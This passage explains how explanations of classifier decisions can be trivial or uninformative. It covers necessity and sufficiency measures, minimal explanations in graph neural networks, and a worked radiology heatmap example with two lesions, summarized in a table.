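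The most obvious trivial explanation is the whole scan. A less obvious one is a region that contains the lesion and a lot of irrelevant tissue. Azzolin and colleagues prove that adding irrelevant parts to an explanation doesn't change its score on several common necessity measures. They propose removing a fixed number of parts at random. If we remove two parts from {A, C}, "cat" always disappears. If the region also contains two patches of wallpaper, removing two of its four parts hides both the ears and the tail only one time in six.

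*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses "trivial explanation" in a different sense, for the smallest part of a graph that keeps the label, which the conference version calls a "minimal explanation". Such an explanation can also be uninformative. Suppose one classifier tests whether a graph has any connection, and another tests whether no point is isolated. When a graph passes both tests, a single connection is a smallest explanation for both classifiers, so it can't show which rule a classifier follows.

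Now suppose the scan shows two lesions, either of which is enough for a positive result, and the heatmap marks only the left one. The scale marker does not affect the classifier's output.

| Region | Positive when all else looks healthy | Negative when the region looks healthy | Parts the removal test doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lesion | yes | no | – |
| Both lesions | yes | yes | none |
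| Both lesions and the marker | yes | yes | the marker |
| Whole scan | yes | yes | everything except the lesions |

The left lesion would score well on a measure of sufficiency, but it fails the test of necessity, which is the one the radiologist needs. An accurate caption for the heatmap would be "this lesion is enough for a positive result, but the scan would have been positive without it". To support the radiologist's claim, the heatmap has to mark both lesions.
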